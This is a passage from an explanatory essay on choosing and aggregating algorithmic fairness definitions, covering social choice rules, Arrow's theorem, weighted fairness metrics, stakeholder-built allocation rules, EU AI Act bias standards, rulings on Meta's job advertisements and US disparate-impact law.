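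The framework also assumes that stakeholders report their preferences honestly. Under an equally weighted sum, applicants could get Z instead of X by tripling the benefits they report. Under maximin, a stakeholder can gain by understating its benefits. If the office reported half its true benefits, the rule would choose Z instead of Y, raising the office's real benefit from 5.5 to 8.

### Voting and Arrow's theorem

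The city could avoid scales by asking each party only to rank the designs. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn such rankings into a collective ranking. If there are at least two voters and three options, no rule can produce a consistent collective ranking from every possible set of individual rankings and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
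- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

The Borda count, a voting method, fails the second condition. It gives a design one point for every design a voter ranks below it, so X gets four points, Z three and Y two. Suppose an official adds two poor designs, worth (3.6, 4, 4) and (3.3, 3, 3). Both are worse than Z for everyone, but applicants prefer both to X. The totals become nine for Z and eight for X, so adding two designs that nobody would choose changes the winner from X to Z. Strict priority meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because the party at the top of the order always gets its first choice.

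Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to every rule in this section. It doesn't cover sums and maximin, because they use benefits that can be compared across parties as well as rankings, or the Nash product, because it uses a meaningful zero for each party. Knowing how strongly each party feels isn't enough to avoid the theorem without either comparable benefits or a meaningful zero. The theorem also doesn't cover majority voting when there are only two designs, or when the designs run from lenient to strict and each party prefers designs closer to its favourite. A city that only wants to reject unacceptable designs doesn't need a complete ranking.

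*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that groups of AI agents fail to reach a perfectly fair consensus because of a mathematical constraint, not because of poor training. This goes too far, because Arrow showed that no ranking rule works for every possible disagreement, not that any particular negotiation must fail. Agents that talk to each other can also explain how much is at stake for them, or change their minds. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) draws a more useful lesson, which is to ask what properties a rule preserves instead of looking for one best rule.

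*Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (Aird, Štefancová et al., 2024) describes a recommender system that uses voting to combine definitions of fairness. Each fairness concern is represented by a software agent with its own definition. When a user arrives, the system chooses which agents to involve, based on how unfair recent recommendations have been by each agent's definition and, in some versions, on the user's tastes. The chosen agents and an ordinary recommender then rank or score the items, and a rule combines the results.

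The researchers tested the system on film ratings and on a microlending dataset with 4,005 lenders. The three lending agents had different aims:

- One wanted loans above $5,000 to appear near the top of lenders' lists.
- Another wanted loans from countries with low funding rates to get as much useful exposure as other loans.
- The third wanted a fifth of all recommendations to come from sectors with low funding rates.

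The Borda count preserved accuracy fairly well but improved fairness least. Copeland, a method based on pairwise contests, was fairer. Adding up scores instead of rankings gave the best results. On the lending data, this method scored above 0.9 out of 1 for fairness with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Involving only the worst-treated agent each time, whatever the user's tastes, made the results very fair but much less accurate.

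This suggests that rankings discard useful information, as one would expect from Arrow's theorem. However, Aird and colleagues chose the size of the score bonus for favoured items because it had worked well in earlier research. They also picked the fairness definitions themselves, without consulting stakeholders. Their overall fairness score also involves a moral choice, because it penalises unequal treatment of the agents. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 average 0.75, but the measure gives them about 0.69.

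### Putting weights on definitions

Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that anyone who cares about several measures should combine them with a weighted sum. The argument adapts a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi:

1. For each measure of fairness or accuracy, imagine a judge who cares about nothing else.
2. Suppose every judge is indifferent between two gambles over how a system will turn out. The overall verdict should then be indifferent too.
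3. The only overall scores that always satisfy this condition are weighted sums of the judges' scores, plus a constant.

The argument depends on the second step. Suppose one option guarantees a score of 5 on each of two measures, while under another a coin toss decides between scores of (10, 0) and (0, 10). Both judges expect 5 either way, so the second step requires the overall verdict to treat the options as equal. But the coin toss is certain to produce a system that fails one measure completely. Someone who favours maximin or the Nash product would reject the second step for this reason.

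Kinney accepts that the objection is powerful when the scores stand for people's well-being, since one person's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss. But Kinney replies that the judges are imaginary, and nobody suffers when a measure gets a low score. This reply is convincing for two ways of measuring accuracy, but much weaker when a definition protects a particular group. If the false positive rate scores 0, real applicants face needless investigations, and a high predictive value doesn't compensate them.

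Kinney deliberately leaves the weights to moral and political debate, and warns that when measures have different ranges, one can dominate the others. In his COMPAS example, the average score among defendants who did not reoffend, converted to a probability, was about 0.44 for black defendants and 0.29 for others. The accuracy penalty for the same predictions was 0.459 on one standard scale and 0.740 on another. To halve the racial gap, a court that gave fairness and accuracy equal weight would accept an accuracy penalty up to 16% larger on the first scale but only 10% larger on the second.

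#### Eight measures on one scale

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, reduce this problem by expressing eight fairness measures in the same form. Each is a ratio between a disadvantaged and an advantaged group, with 1 meaning parity. The eight come from three choices:

- whether to compare individuals or group averages;
- whether to treat existing differences between groups as legitimate or as the result of injustice;
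- whether to include everyone or only people who really have the outcome.

Stakeholders give each measure a weight, and the developer trains a model to minimise

prediction error − λ × (weighted sum of the eight ratios)

where λ sets the importance of fairness as a whole. The researchers tested the method on COMPAS, German credit, American census and American health survey data. In two case studies, they varied the weights on an individual measure, which compares similar people who have the outcome, and a group measure, which compares average predictions.

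| Weight on individual and group measures | COMPAS data: individual, group | Health data: individual, group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.87, 0.92 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.70, 0.92 | 0.81, 0.93 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.68, 0.94 | 0.72, 0.95 |

The framework takes its ratios from an American employment guideline that uses 0.8 as a warning level. If the parties adopted 0.8 as the minimum for both measures, two of the health settings would pass, but none of the COMPAS settings would. A weight of 0.9 gives a measure a large influence on training but doesn't guarantee an acceptable result on that measure. In a few cases, including on the COMPAS data, increasing the group measure's weight when it was already close to 1 made both measures worse.

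These figures are better evidence of how weights behave than of what any real party would accept, because Rahman and colleagues relied on their own reading of the literature to assign measures to public safety advocates, civil rights organisations and others. The COMPAS results need particular caution because some of the model's inputs may have revealed the outcome it was predicting. The unadjusted model was right about 96.6% of the time, whereas COMPAS itself was right for about 65% of the defendants in ProPublica's data.

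### Looking for compromises before choosing one

A developer can also look for many Pareto-optimal designs and then choose among them. *A Multi-Objective Optimization Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Fairness-Aware Recommendation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes Multi-FR, a system that does this for recommendations. Multi-FR aims for accurate recommendations, equally good service for different groups of users, and a fair share of exposure for different groups of items.

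At each step of training, Multi-FR finds the small change to the model that would help each aim most, then searches for a combined change that helps all of them. When no such change exists, the model has met a necessary condition for Pareto optimality. The researchers train the model five times and keep the version whose largest loss is smallest. They call this the "least misery" strategy, a form of maximin.

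Wu and colleagues added Multi-FR to a standard recommender and tested its top ten recommendations on 943 people's film ratings. The gap in service between men and women fell by 27%, and the unfairness in exposure between film genres fell by 32%. The best competing method reduced them by 14% and 24%. The top ten included 20.6% of the films that users turned out to like, down from 21.5% with the standard recommender alone. On music data from Last.fm, Multi-FR again did best on fairness but found fewer of the items that people liked than any other method tested.

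The comparison favours Multi-FR because it was trained on the two unfairness measures, while the other methods were designed for different definitions of fairness. But Multi-FR also did better on a general measure of inequality in exposure, so the choice of definitions does not fully explain its advantage.

The researchers present automatic weights as an advantage because nobody has to set them by hand, but the weights depend on the units used to measure each aim. Suppose two aims pull the model in unrelated directions with equal force, so that each gets a weight of 0.5. Doubling the scale of the second aim changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, even though its importance hasn't changed. The final choice also depends on how each aim is measured. Extending the list from 10 films to 20 nearly doubles the measured unfairness to users, from 0.99 to 1.92, mainly because the measure adds up gaps over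 more positions. Unfairness in exposure rises only from 0.82 to 0.88. A rule based on the largest loss could therefore give priority to users simply because the list is longer.

#### Deciding what outcomes are worth

Gupta and colleagues start with the people affected. Their method has four steps:

1. State what each outcome is worth to the decision maker and to the decision subjects.
2. Choose the social planner's standard, either egalitarian (the smallest gaps between groups) or Rawlsian (the best result for the worst-off group).
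3. Train a model to predict outcomes, then calculate the results of many possible decision policies.
4. Plot the Pareto-optimal policies so that stakeholders can see the trade-offs before choosing one.

The researchers applied this to invented credit and hiring data, two real credit datasets and hospital records of patients with sepsis. On the German credit data, the Rawlsian planner could choose a policy that kept about 98% of the lender's maximum benefit. Closing the gap between men and women completely, as a strict egalitarian would want, left the lender with less than 75%. A regulator who insisted on equality without first seeing these figures might reduce the lender's benefit far more than intended.

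The planner can also gain from random decisions. For example, a lender can make approval gradually more likely as the score rises, instead of approving everyone above a threshold. In the benefit screen example, choosing between designs X and Z by a coin toss gives expected benefits of 3.5, 8.5 and 8.5. This is better than the fourth design, which gives 3.5, 8.4 and 8.4 and which no weighted sum would choose.

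Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of randomisation by calculating how much of the space between a poor result and an ideal one the available trade-offs covered. With separate rules for men and women, randomisation raised this share from 63% to 96% on the German test data under the egalitarian standard, but made little difference under the Rawlsian one. Randomisation also means that two identical applicants may get different answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest limiting it to cases where the prediction is very uncertain, and say that lenders would need to explain and justify it.

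The values in the first step matter just as much. In the German example, an approved loan is worth 10 to an applicant who repays it and −5 to one who defaults. Refusal is worth −1 to someone who would have repaid and 0 to someone who would not. If *p* is the chance of repayment, approval is worth 15*p* − 5 on average and refusal −*p*, so approval is better for the applicant whenever *p* is above 31%. If default were worth −10, the figure would rise to 48%, and refusing an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying would count as helping them instead of harming them. The researchers say that their conclusions about randomisation don't depend on the exact numbers, and acknowledge that stakeholders may dispute them. Applicants would have good reason to dispute the numbers, because they determine which refusals the system counts as harmful.

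### Whether weights hide a moral choice

A critic could object that choosing a weight of 0.5 means deciding how much harm to one group is acceptable for the sake of another, even though it looks like a technical choice. Equal weights are no more neutral than other weights, because their meaning depends on how each fairness measure is scaled.

This is a good objection to secret or automatic weights, but not to weights in general. Any design choice implies a weight, just as a spam filter's threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Stating the weight openly lets people challenge it.

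Using weights can also reveal that people agree on the choice even when they disagree on the weights. If residents think an applicant's point should count three times and applicants think it should count five times, both groups should choose Z. The city can test the full range of weights people are prepared to defend, and it has to settle the dispute only if the winning option changes within that range.

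A subtler version of the objection is that people don't value each definition separately. For example, a high false positive rate may matter far more when applicants can't appeal. Expressing this requires a more complicated weighted sum, which fewer people will understand. Kinney points out that the theorem still holds if the scores reflect how the measures interact.

### Claims that may not be open to trade

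Suppose design X performs so well for the office and residents partly because it treats a foreign surname as grounds for suspicion. A weighted sum could reduce X's score for this, but a large enough saving would outweigh any penalty. Many people think a right against discrimination shouldn't work like that, because the point of having the right is that other people's convenience doesn't override it.

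This objection seems correct, and the best response is to exclude X before comparing the other designs. Z would then be the best design under the sum and the Nash product, and Y would be the best under maximin. European equality law makes a broadly similar distinction. Treating people worse because of their ethnic origin is unlawful with few exceptions, but an apparently neutral rule that disadvantages an ethnic group may be lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

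Only some claims can have this absolute status. A city can refuse to use surnames whatever else it decides, but because of the impossibility theorems, it can't unconditionally guarantee equal predictive values, false positive rates and false negative rates together. Absolute limits therefore work better for how an institution treats people than for a long list of statistical equalities. Some limits would end the comparison, as the ban on government risk profiling that Amnesty International calls for would exclude X, Y and Z.

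Even when a right is absolute, a city has to decide how strong the evidence of a violation must be before it stops using a system. Amsterdam could not rule out that its model discriminated, but no test can completely rule that out for any system, including one run by caseworkers. If a small risk of discrimination were enough to exclude a design, the city would have no way to screen applications. To set the standard of evidence, it has to weigh the harm of running a discriminatory system against the harm of abandoning a fair one.

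## Who may choose the definition, and how they answer for it

Somebody has to set that standard of evidence, just as somebody has to choose a definition or a weight. Such a choice is correct if the best arguments support it, and legitimate if somebody with the right to make it does so through a process that gives even the losing side a reason to accept the result.

Whether a definition is right and whether the person or body that chose it had the authority to do so are separate questions. Suppose the city's head of investigations decides privately that the benefit screen should have equal false positive rates. There are good arguments for that choice, but applicants could still ask who gave the official the power to make it, and a successor could reverse it just as privately. Now suppose the elected council hears from claimants, debates the matter in public and votes for equal predictive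 values. An honest applicant in group B may think the council was wrong, but she knows who decided and can campaign to change the decision.

Careful people can hear each other's arguments and still prefer different definitions, so the city can't wait for them to agree. But following a proper procedure doesn't make every choice acceptable. If the council voted to treat foreign surnames as suspicious, it would still wrong the people who have them.

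### The case for each chooser

The developer knows which options exist. Only someone who understands the screen can tell the city that equalising false positive rates, while holding group B's predictive value at 60%, would mean missing 72% of that group's errors. But knowing an option's consequences doesn't give anyone the authority to decide who should bear them. A vendor also has a commercial reason to prefer whichever definition its product already meets, as Northpointe did.

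The operator knows the setting and has to deal with the results. In Amsterdam, an alderman who answered to the city council stopped the pilot and explained why, but a private company has no council to answer to. The main objection is that the operator has a stake in the choice. A welfare office saves money when it catches errors, and it would be deciding how many needless investigations are acceptable.

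A legislature represents the whole public, and its rules protect people equally in every town. But the people a system assesses may be a small minority of voters, and Dong and colleagues found that other people misjudge what welfare claimants want. Laws are also too general to specify the right measure for every use. A regulator can be more specific but is further removed from the voters.

A court is independent of the operator and can stop an unlawful system, as courts did with SyRI and with Idaho's care budgets. But it hears only the cases that people bring, often after the harm has happened. It also decides whether a choice is lawful, so it does not settle which definition to use when several are lawful.

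The people affected bear the consequences of mistakes and know things that officials miss. They have an interest in the outcome, but so does everyone else on this list. A stronger objection to letting them choose is that they disagree with one another, so it is hard for anyone to speak for them. In the credit study by Luo, Nakao and colleagues, participants chose many different definitions, although all were playing the part of applicants.

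These objections apply to different parts of the decision, which suggests dividing it up. The legislature can rule out some designs and require reasons for the rest, so that the operator no longer sets the limits on its own conduct. The developer can work out what each remaining design would do, the operator can choose among them together with the people affected, and a court can check that everyone kept to the rules.

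### Consultation, a share and a veto

"Involving" people in a decision can mean very different amounts of power.

| Form of involvement | What the party can do | What it offers a party that rejects the system altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give an opinion that the operator may ignore | A hearing, and an objection on the record |
| A share in the decision | Cast votes that count towards the result | Influence over which system the operator uses, but not over whether it uses one, unless "no system" is an option |
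| A veto | Block the decision | The result it wants, unless somebody can override the veto |

Amsterdam's Participation Council was only consulted, so the city could drop a few variables and carry on.

For people who reject the system, sharing in the decision can be worse than being consulted, because taking part may look like consent. Suppose a panel of ten must choose between the strict, moderate and lenient screens. Four members want no screen at all, three want the moderate one and three want the lenient one. If the ballot lists only the three screens, the four opponents may vote for the lenient one as the least bad. The city can then announce that 70% of the panel supports it, although four of those seven voters oppose any screen. If the ballot includes "no screen", that option comes first with four votes. That is not a majority, but it shows the city that the question of whether to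 have a screen is still unsettled.

A veto offers much stronger protection, but blocking a system only restores the process that came before it. In Amsterdam, that process relied on caseworkers whose decisions had shown bias in the city's own tests. A party with a veto can also hold out for unrelated concessions. One compromise is a veto that delays the system until the operator has answered the objection in public and an elected body has voted to override it. This seems a reasonable minimum for a system that can cut off someone's income.

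*Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) reports that recent evaluations of Amsterdam's AI policies found that residents often became involved late, and mainly to be consulted or to lend legitimacy. The researchers tried a different approach with the city, collecting 331 complete responses to an online survey and holding workshops with 30 people, mostly older residents and representatives of youth organisations. Participants worked out the conditions under which they would accept air quality monitoring, digital identity on public transport and video surveillance. They considered what data each system would collect and how, who would benefit, and which safeguards it needed.

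Between 94% and 96% of respondents accepted air quality sensors in public spaces. But participants rejected predictive systems for law enforcement, and they rejected sensors in private or semi-private spaces whatever the benefits. A process limited to questions about safeguards would not let participants reject a use outright. The study was small and dealt more with privacy than with fairness between groups, but one of Fontes and Jansen's findings applies to both. In the workshops, who decides on a trade-off mattered as much as the technical safeguards.

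### Product, policy and implementation

Knowing what kind of fairness question is being asked helps in deciding who should answer it. Bakalar and colleagues sort these questions into three levels. One of their examples is a system that removes bullying from a social network, using human moderators and a model trained on the moderators' decisions.

| Level | Typical question | Who has to fix a problem |
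|---|---|---|
| Product | Are the product's goals fair, and how should it trade off different people's interests? | Senior managers, who may need to change the goals and move resources |
| Policy | Does the rule against bullying take account of what different groups experience? | The people who write the rules |
| Implementation | Do the moderators and the model apply the rule, and the chosen trade-off, properly for every group? | Engineers, and the people who instruct the moderators |

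This makes it harder to send a complaint to the wrong person. If tests find no disparity in how the model applies the rule but people still think they are treated unfairly, the company has to re-examine the rule or the product. Likewise, if applicants in the invented city object to profiling, the data team can't answer them by showing that the profiling is accurate.

The division also exposes policy choices that look technical. Suppose the system misses 20 of group A's 100 bullying posts, and engineers must keep the group's false negative rate at 20% to match group B's. Members of group A then publish another 100 bullying posts, so obviously abusive that the system catches them all. The group's false negative rate falls to 10%, and the engineers would have to let through 20 more bullying posts to bring it back to 20%. Bakalar and colleagues argue that a company should not treat one group's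 bullying more leniently as a side effect of a metric. If it wants to treat groups differently, the people responsible for the policy or the product should decide that openly.

Their own starting point, applying the same threshold to every group, is also a moral choice. They allow exceptions, but a party that wants equal error rates has to argue for one, unlike a party that wants equal thresholds.

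The bigger limitation is that everyone in the table's right-hand column works for the same company. Bakalar and colleagues want the company to consult experts and people with experience of the harm, but leave the details to future work. A clear chain of responsibility helps people outside the company only if someone can make the company explain its decisions.

### Letting stakeholders build the rule

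In the 2019 paper *WeBuildAI*, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues gave outsiders a share in the decision. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food from shops and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries. Someone has to choose which organisation receives each donation. A nearby pantry saves the volunteer time, but one further away may serve poorer people or have gone longer without a delivery.

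The researchers invited the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to build the rule for making that choice:

1. Each participant chose the factors that should matter, such as travel time, local poverty, the number of people the organisation serves, and the time since its last donation.
2. The participant compared pairs of imaginary recipients and said which should get the food. A program estimated how much weight the participant gave to each factor. For example, someone who repeatedly picks a poorer pantry ten minutes further away must care more about that difference in poverty than about ten minutes of driving.
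3. The participant also wrote an explicit rule by giving points to each factor.
4. The researchers showed the participant how the two models behaved, and the participant chose the one that better matched their beliefs.
5. For every new donation, all the chosen models rank the possible recipients. The Borda count then combines their rankings.
6. A member of staff sees the top recommendations with an explanation, and makes the final decision.

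The participants also had to decide how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the weight to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

These weights can decide who gets the food. In this invented case, the models within each group agree on how to rank three pantries:

| Group | Weight | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
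|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | East | North | West |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | West | East | North |
| Volunteers | 19 | North | West | East |
| Donors | 11 | North | East | West |

Each group's first choice earns two points and its second choice earns one, multiplied by the group's weight. East gets 127 points, North 106 and West 67, so the food goes to East. If the four groups had equal weights, the food would go to North.

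When Lee and colleagues ran the combined rule on the charity's past donations, it sent more food than the staff did to places with higher poverty and worse access to groceries, without making the service less efficient. Participants felt their models represented them and thought the process was fairer. Building the models also revealed that the staff had been making inconsistent decisions.

This is good evidence that people without technical training can help write a rule, and that the result can be better than the operator's own. But the setting had unusually little conflict. Everyone wanted the food to reach people who needed it, and a bad decision didn't involve accusing anyone of anything. The people who would eat the food had no models, so the recipient organisations had to represent them. The charity's staff, who ran the service, had nearly half the votes, although the participants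 as a whole gave them that weight. The models could vote only on where to send food, so someone who didn't want the charity to use an algorithm couldn't express that view through a model.

### Reopening the choice

A rule that people agree on today may suit them less in two years. Researchers writing in *Management Information Systems Quarterly* in 2026 therefore treat fairness as something an organisation has to keep managing, like cybersecurity. Their theory, Fairness Adaptation through AI-augmented Responsiveness (FAIR), is unrelated to the recommendation method called Problem (FAIR).

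Livingston's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the co-author Jing Tian, describes three sources of lasting tension. Conceptions of fairness conflict with one another, fairness conflicts with goals such as profit, and what is fair to an individual may be unfair to a group or to society. In Tian's example of a hospital emergency department, a doctor may want the same criteria for every patient, a patient advocate may want priority for neglected communities, and an administrator may want to treat as many people as possible.

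The theory divides a system into its data, its model, and the rules that turn predictions into decisions. At each of these layers, the organisation repeats a cycle:

1. Software agents monitor the system and report growing disparities.
2. People decide which of them matter.
3. The agents propose and test changes.
4. People weigh up the trade-offs and approve a change or reject it.

A central team sets minimum standards for monitoring, documentation and human approval, and the team behind each system adapts them. A product recommendation tool could make routine adjustments with little review, but a tool that affects medical treatment would need much more.

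In the benefit screen, an agent might notice that wrongful flags in group B were rising. Checking each layer could show whether the caseworkers' labels had changed, the model had become less accurate, or somebody had lowered the threshold. Such monitoring is more useful than a single audit before launch, since Amsterdam's model behaved differently once it was used on real applicants.

The comparison with cybersecurity is only partly right, because security staff usually agree that a stolen password is a problem, while the parties to a fairness dispute disagree about which disparities are problems. An agent can't look for those problems until somebody has chosen what to measure. Frequent adjustments could also let an operator change the definition gradually without ever having to defend the change. The theory calls for human approval and stakeholder feedback, but an employee who approves changes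 still works for the operator. Outsiders would need to know when a change affects the definition itself, not just how well the system meets it.

### How far European law fixes the definition

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in welfare, hiring, credit and education. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. They must also consider their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure, which matters when caseworkers have labelled one group's harmless slips as errors. But the article doesn't mention false positive rates, calibration or any other fairness definition.

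These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as welfare and hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reasons were delays in finishing technical standards and setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

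The same law lets developers and operators use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. They must show that other data wouldn't work, keep the sensitive data secure, give no other party access to it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The ban on sharing protects people's privacy, but it seems likely to leave outside auditors writing tests for others to run, as the reporters in Amsterdam had to do for city staff.

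#### Who writes the standards

Because the Act is so general, much of the detail will come from technical standards, which private standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that it checks whether a finished standard meets the legal requirements but can't otherwise interfere with its technical content. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the part of the law it covers.

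The European Ombudsman was looking into a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that a few large companies dominated the committee on AI standards. The Commission replied that, according to an internal survey, more than half of the committee's members were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent experts. But the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation, reports that 146 of 195 eligible people answered the survey and that the sample may not be representative. Outsiders can't easily check, because the committee doesn't publish its minutes or its members' affiliations. In April 2026, the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* said that important questions about transparency remained,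 given how much these standards could affect fundamental rights.

Outsiders do have some influence. Anyone can comment on a draft during its public enquiry. A draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support after its enquiry closed in January 2026. A standard on the subject appeared in the Official Journal that October.

#### The draft standard on bias

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes what it would require. A company would:

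1. identify the groups at risk, starting with the categories in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights;
2. choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice;
3. set its tolerances before testing the system;
4. record all this in a "bias profile" that forms part of the technical documentation.

The company would have to test its data and the system's outputs. Testing the effects on people's lives would only be a recommendation.

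The draft acknowledges that no system can optimise every metric at once, and it leaves each company to choose its own definition of fairness. This lets the party with the most to gain settle a political question, although imposing one definition on everybody would have meant a private committee settling it. Requiring companies to give reasons and set tolerances in advance makes their choice more defensible, but Napolitano points out that only the company and the authorities would see the bias profile. Most companies would also assess their own systems, without an outside audit. A rejected applicant therefore wouldn't know which definition the company had used and couldn't challenge it.

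The draft's scope is also a problem. According to the German standards body DIN's listing, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it includes bias that is "unwanted" by the developer and the operator according to their own specification. A company might specify that a job advertisement should go to the people most likely to click on it. If most of those people are men, the company could say that the system is working as intended, although equality law doesn't depend on what the company wanted.

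### Two rulings on Facebook's job advertisements

Facebook's delivery of job advertisements shows what equality law can add. The campaign group Global Witness placed advertisements that didn't target either sex. Napolitano reports that in France, women made up 93% of the people who saw an advertisement for preschool teachers, but only 6% of those who saw one for mechanics.

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had indirectly discriminated on the basis of gender. The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights group, and Global Witness had jointly asked for the ruling, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The institute said that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads,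 European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025). On 10 October 2025, France's Defender of Rights also found indirect discrimination. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta disagreed.

Meta argued that it was showing each advertisement to the people most interested in it, and compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine. This is a defence of accurate prediction, much like Northpointe's. It is weak for job advertisements, because people can't apply for a vacancy they never see, and past clicks may reflect the stereotypes that kept women out of a trade. A woman who wants to be a mechanic is unlikely to accept other women's lack of interest as a good reason for not showing her the job.

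The rulings show that the law can reject a result without first choosing a fairness formula. They don't specify what result would be acceptable. Showing each advertisement equally to men and women would satisfy statistical parity, while showing it equally to qualified men and women would satisfy a different definition. The rulings also don't bind Meta as a court judgment would. Campaigners obtained them by running an experiment and taking the results to the authorities, which an individual user could not easily have done.

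### The position in the United States

Results also matter in American employment law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a practice can be unlawful because of its "disparate impact", meaning that it disadvantages one group even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991.

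Suppose hiring software passes 50% of men and 35% of women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7, below the usual warning level of 0.8. If the applicants show that the software causes a disparate impact, the employer has to prove that its use is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicants can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Unequal selection rates can therefore lead to an employer having to justify its software, but the law doesn't require statistical parity.

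Federal enforcement has changed much more than the statute. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding, such as police forces. A president can't repeal Title VII by order, so job applicants can still sue employers for disparate impact. But private individuals have been unable to sue under the funding rules since 2001, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that only the government could enforce them.

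The change leaves more of the work to people who seldom have the evidence. A rejected applicant, for example, knows her own result but not the pass rates for men and women.

### What an accountable choice must record

Since the law leaves so much open, the chooser should at least have to leave a record that others can use. Suppose the invented city decides to use its benefit screen only to offer help, so that a flag leads to a call from an adviser. The record might contain the following:

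| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Options considered | Investigate flagged applicants; investigate fewer of them in group B; call them to offer help; use no screen |
| Who loses under each | Honest applicants in group B; residents who pay for missed errors; people with errors who get no call; applicants whom caseworkers misjudge |
| Reasons | A wrong flag costs an applicant a phone call instead of an investigation |
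| Tolerances | The false negative rates of the two groups must stay within three points of each other |
| Route of challenge | Applicants can ask why they did or didn't get a call; claimants' groups can ask for the results by group |
| Conditions for revision or withdrawal | The scheme stops if the office uses a flag to start an investigation, and ends after two years unless the council renews it |

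The table lists who loses under each option, in the same order as the options, so nobody can claim that the chosen option is harmless. The last row matters because a system meant to help people can later be used for something else. At Dienst Toeslagen, staff looking for abuse could read the notes of colleagues who were advising parents and trying to help them.

A serious objection is that such a record merely makes a choice look respectable after somebody has made it. A developer who tests the original screen first will find that its predictive values and false negative rates are equal. The developer can then write excellent reasons, which may all be true, for caring about those two measures. Amsterdam had a public register of algorithms, a handbook on fairness and procedures for analysing bias, and it still went ahead after its Participation Council had told it to stop.

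The record should be able to change the result. The city should write down the options and tolerances before it sees any test results, and give a dated copy to someone outside the project. People who oppose the system should write their own objections, because an operator may summarise them in its own favour. Using no system should be a real option. Somebody other than the operator, such as the council, should be able to stop the system when it breaches a condition. A guide to assessing effects on fundamental rights, which ETUC summarises, similarly recommends involving affected people before a system goes live and being open with the public.

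A determined operator can still run tests in secret before writing anything down, but these rules make that riskier because the people who ran the tests may later talk. A record also won't satisfy people who think the city should never profile applicants, but it can show them who overruled them and why, which gives them something to challenge in court or at the next election.

Most of this depends on publication. The board of the UWV had an analysis of unequal fines for months before journalists revealed it, so recording a problem internally is not enough. A public body may have to keep its risk indicators secret from fraudsters, but it can still publish the definition, the tolerances and the error rates. An applicant with hidden savings learns nothing useful from knowing that two groups' false negative rates must stay within three percentage points of each other.
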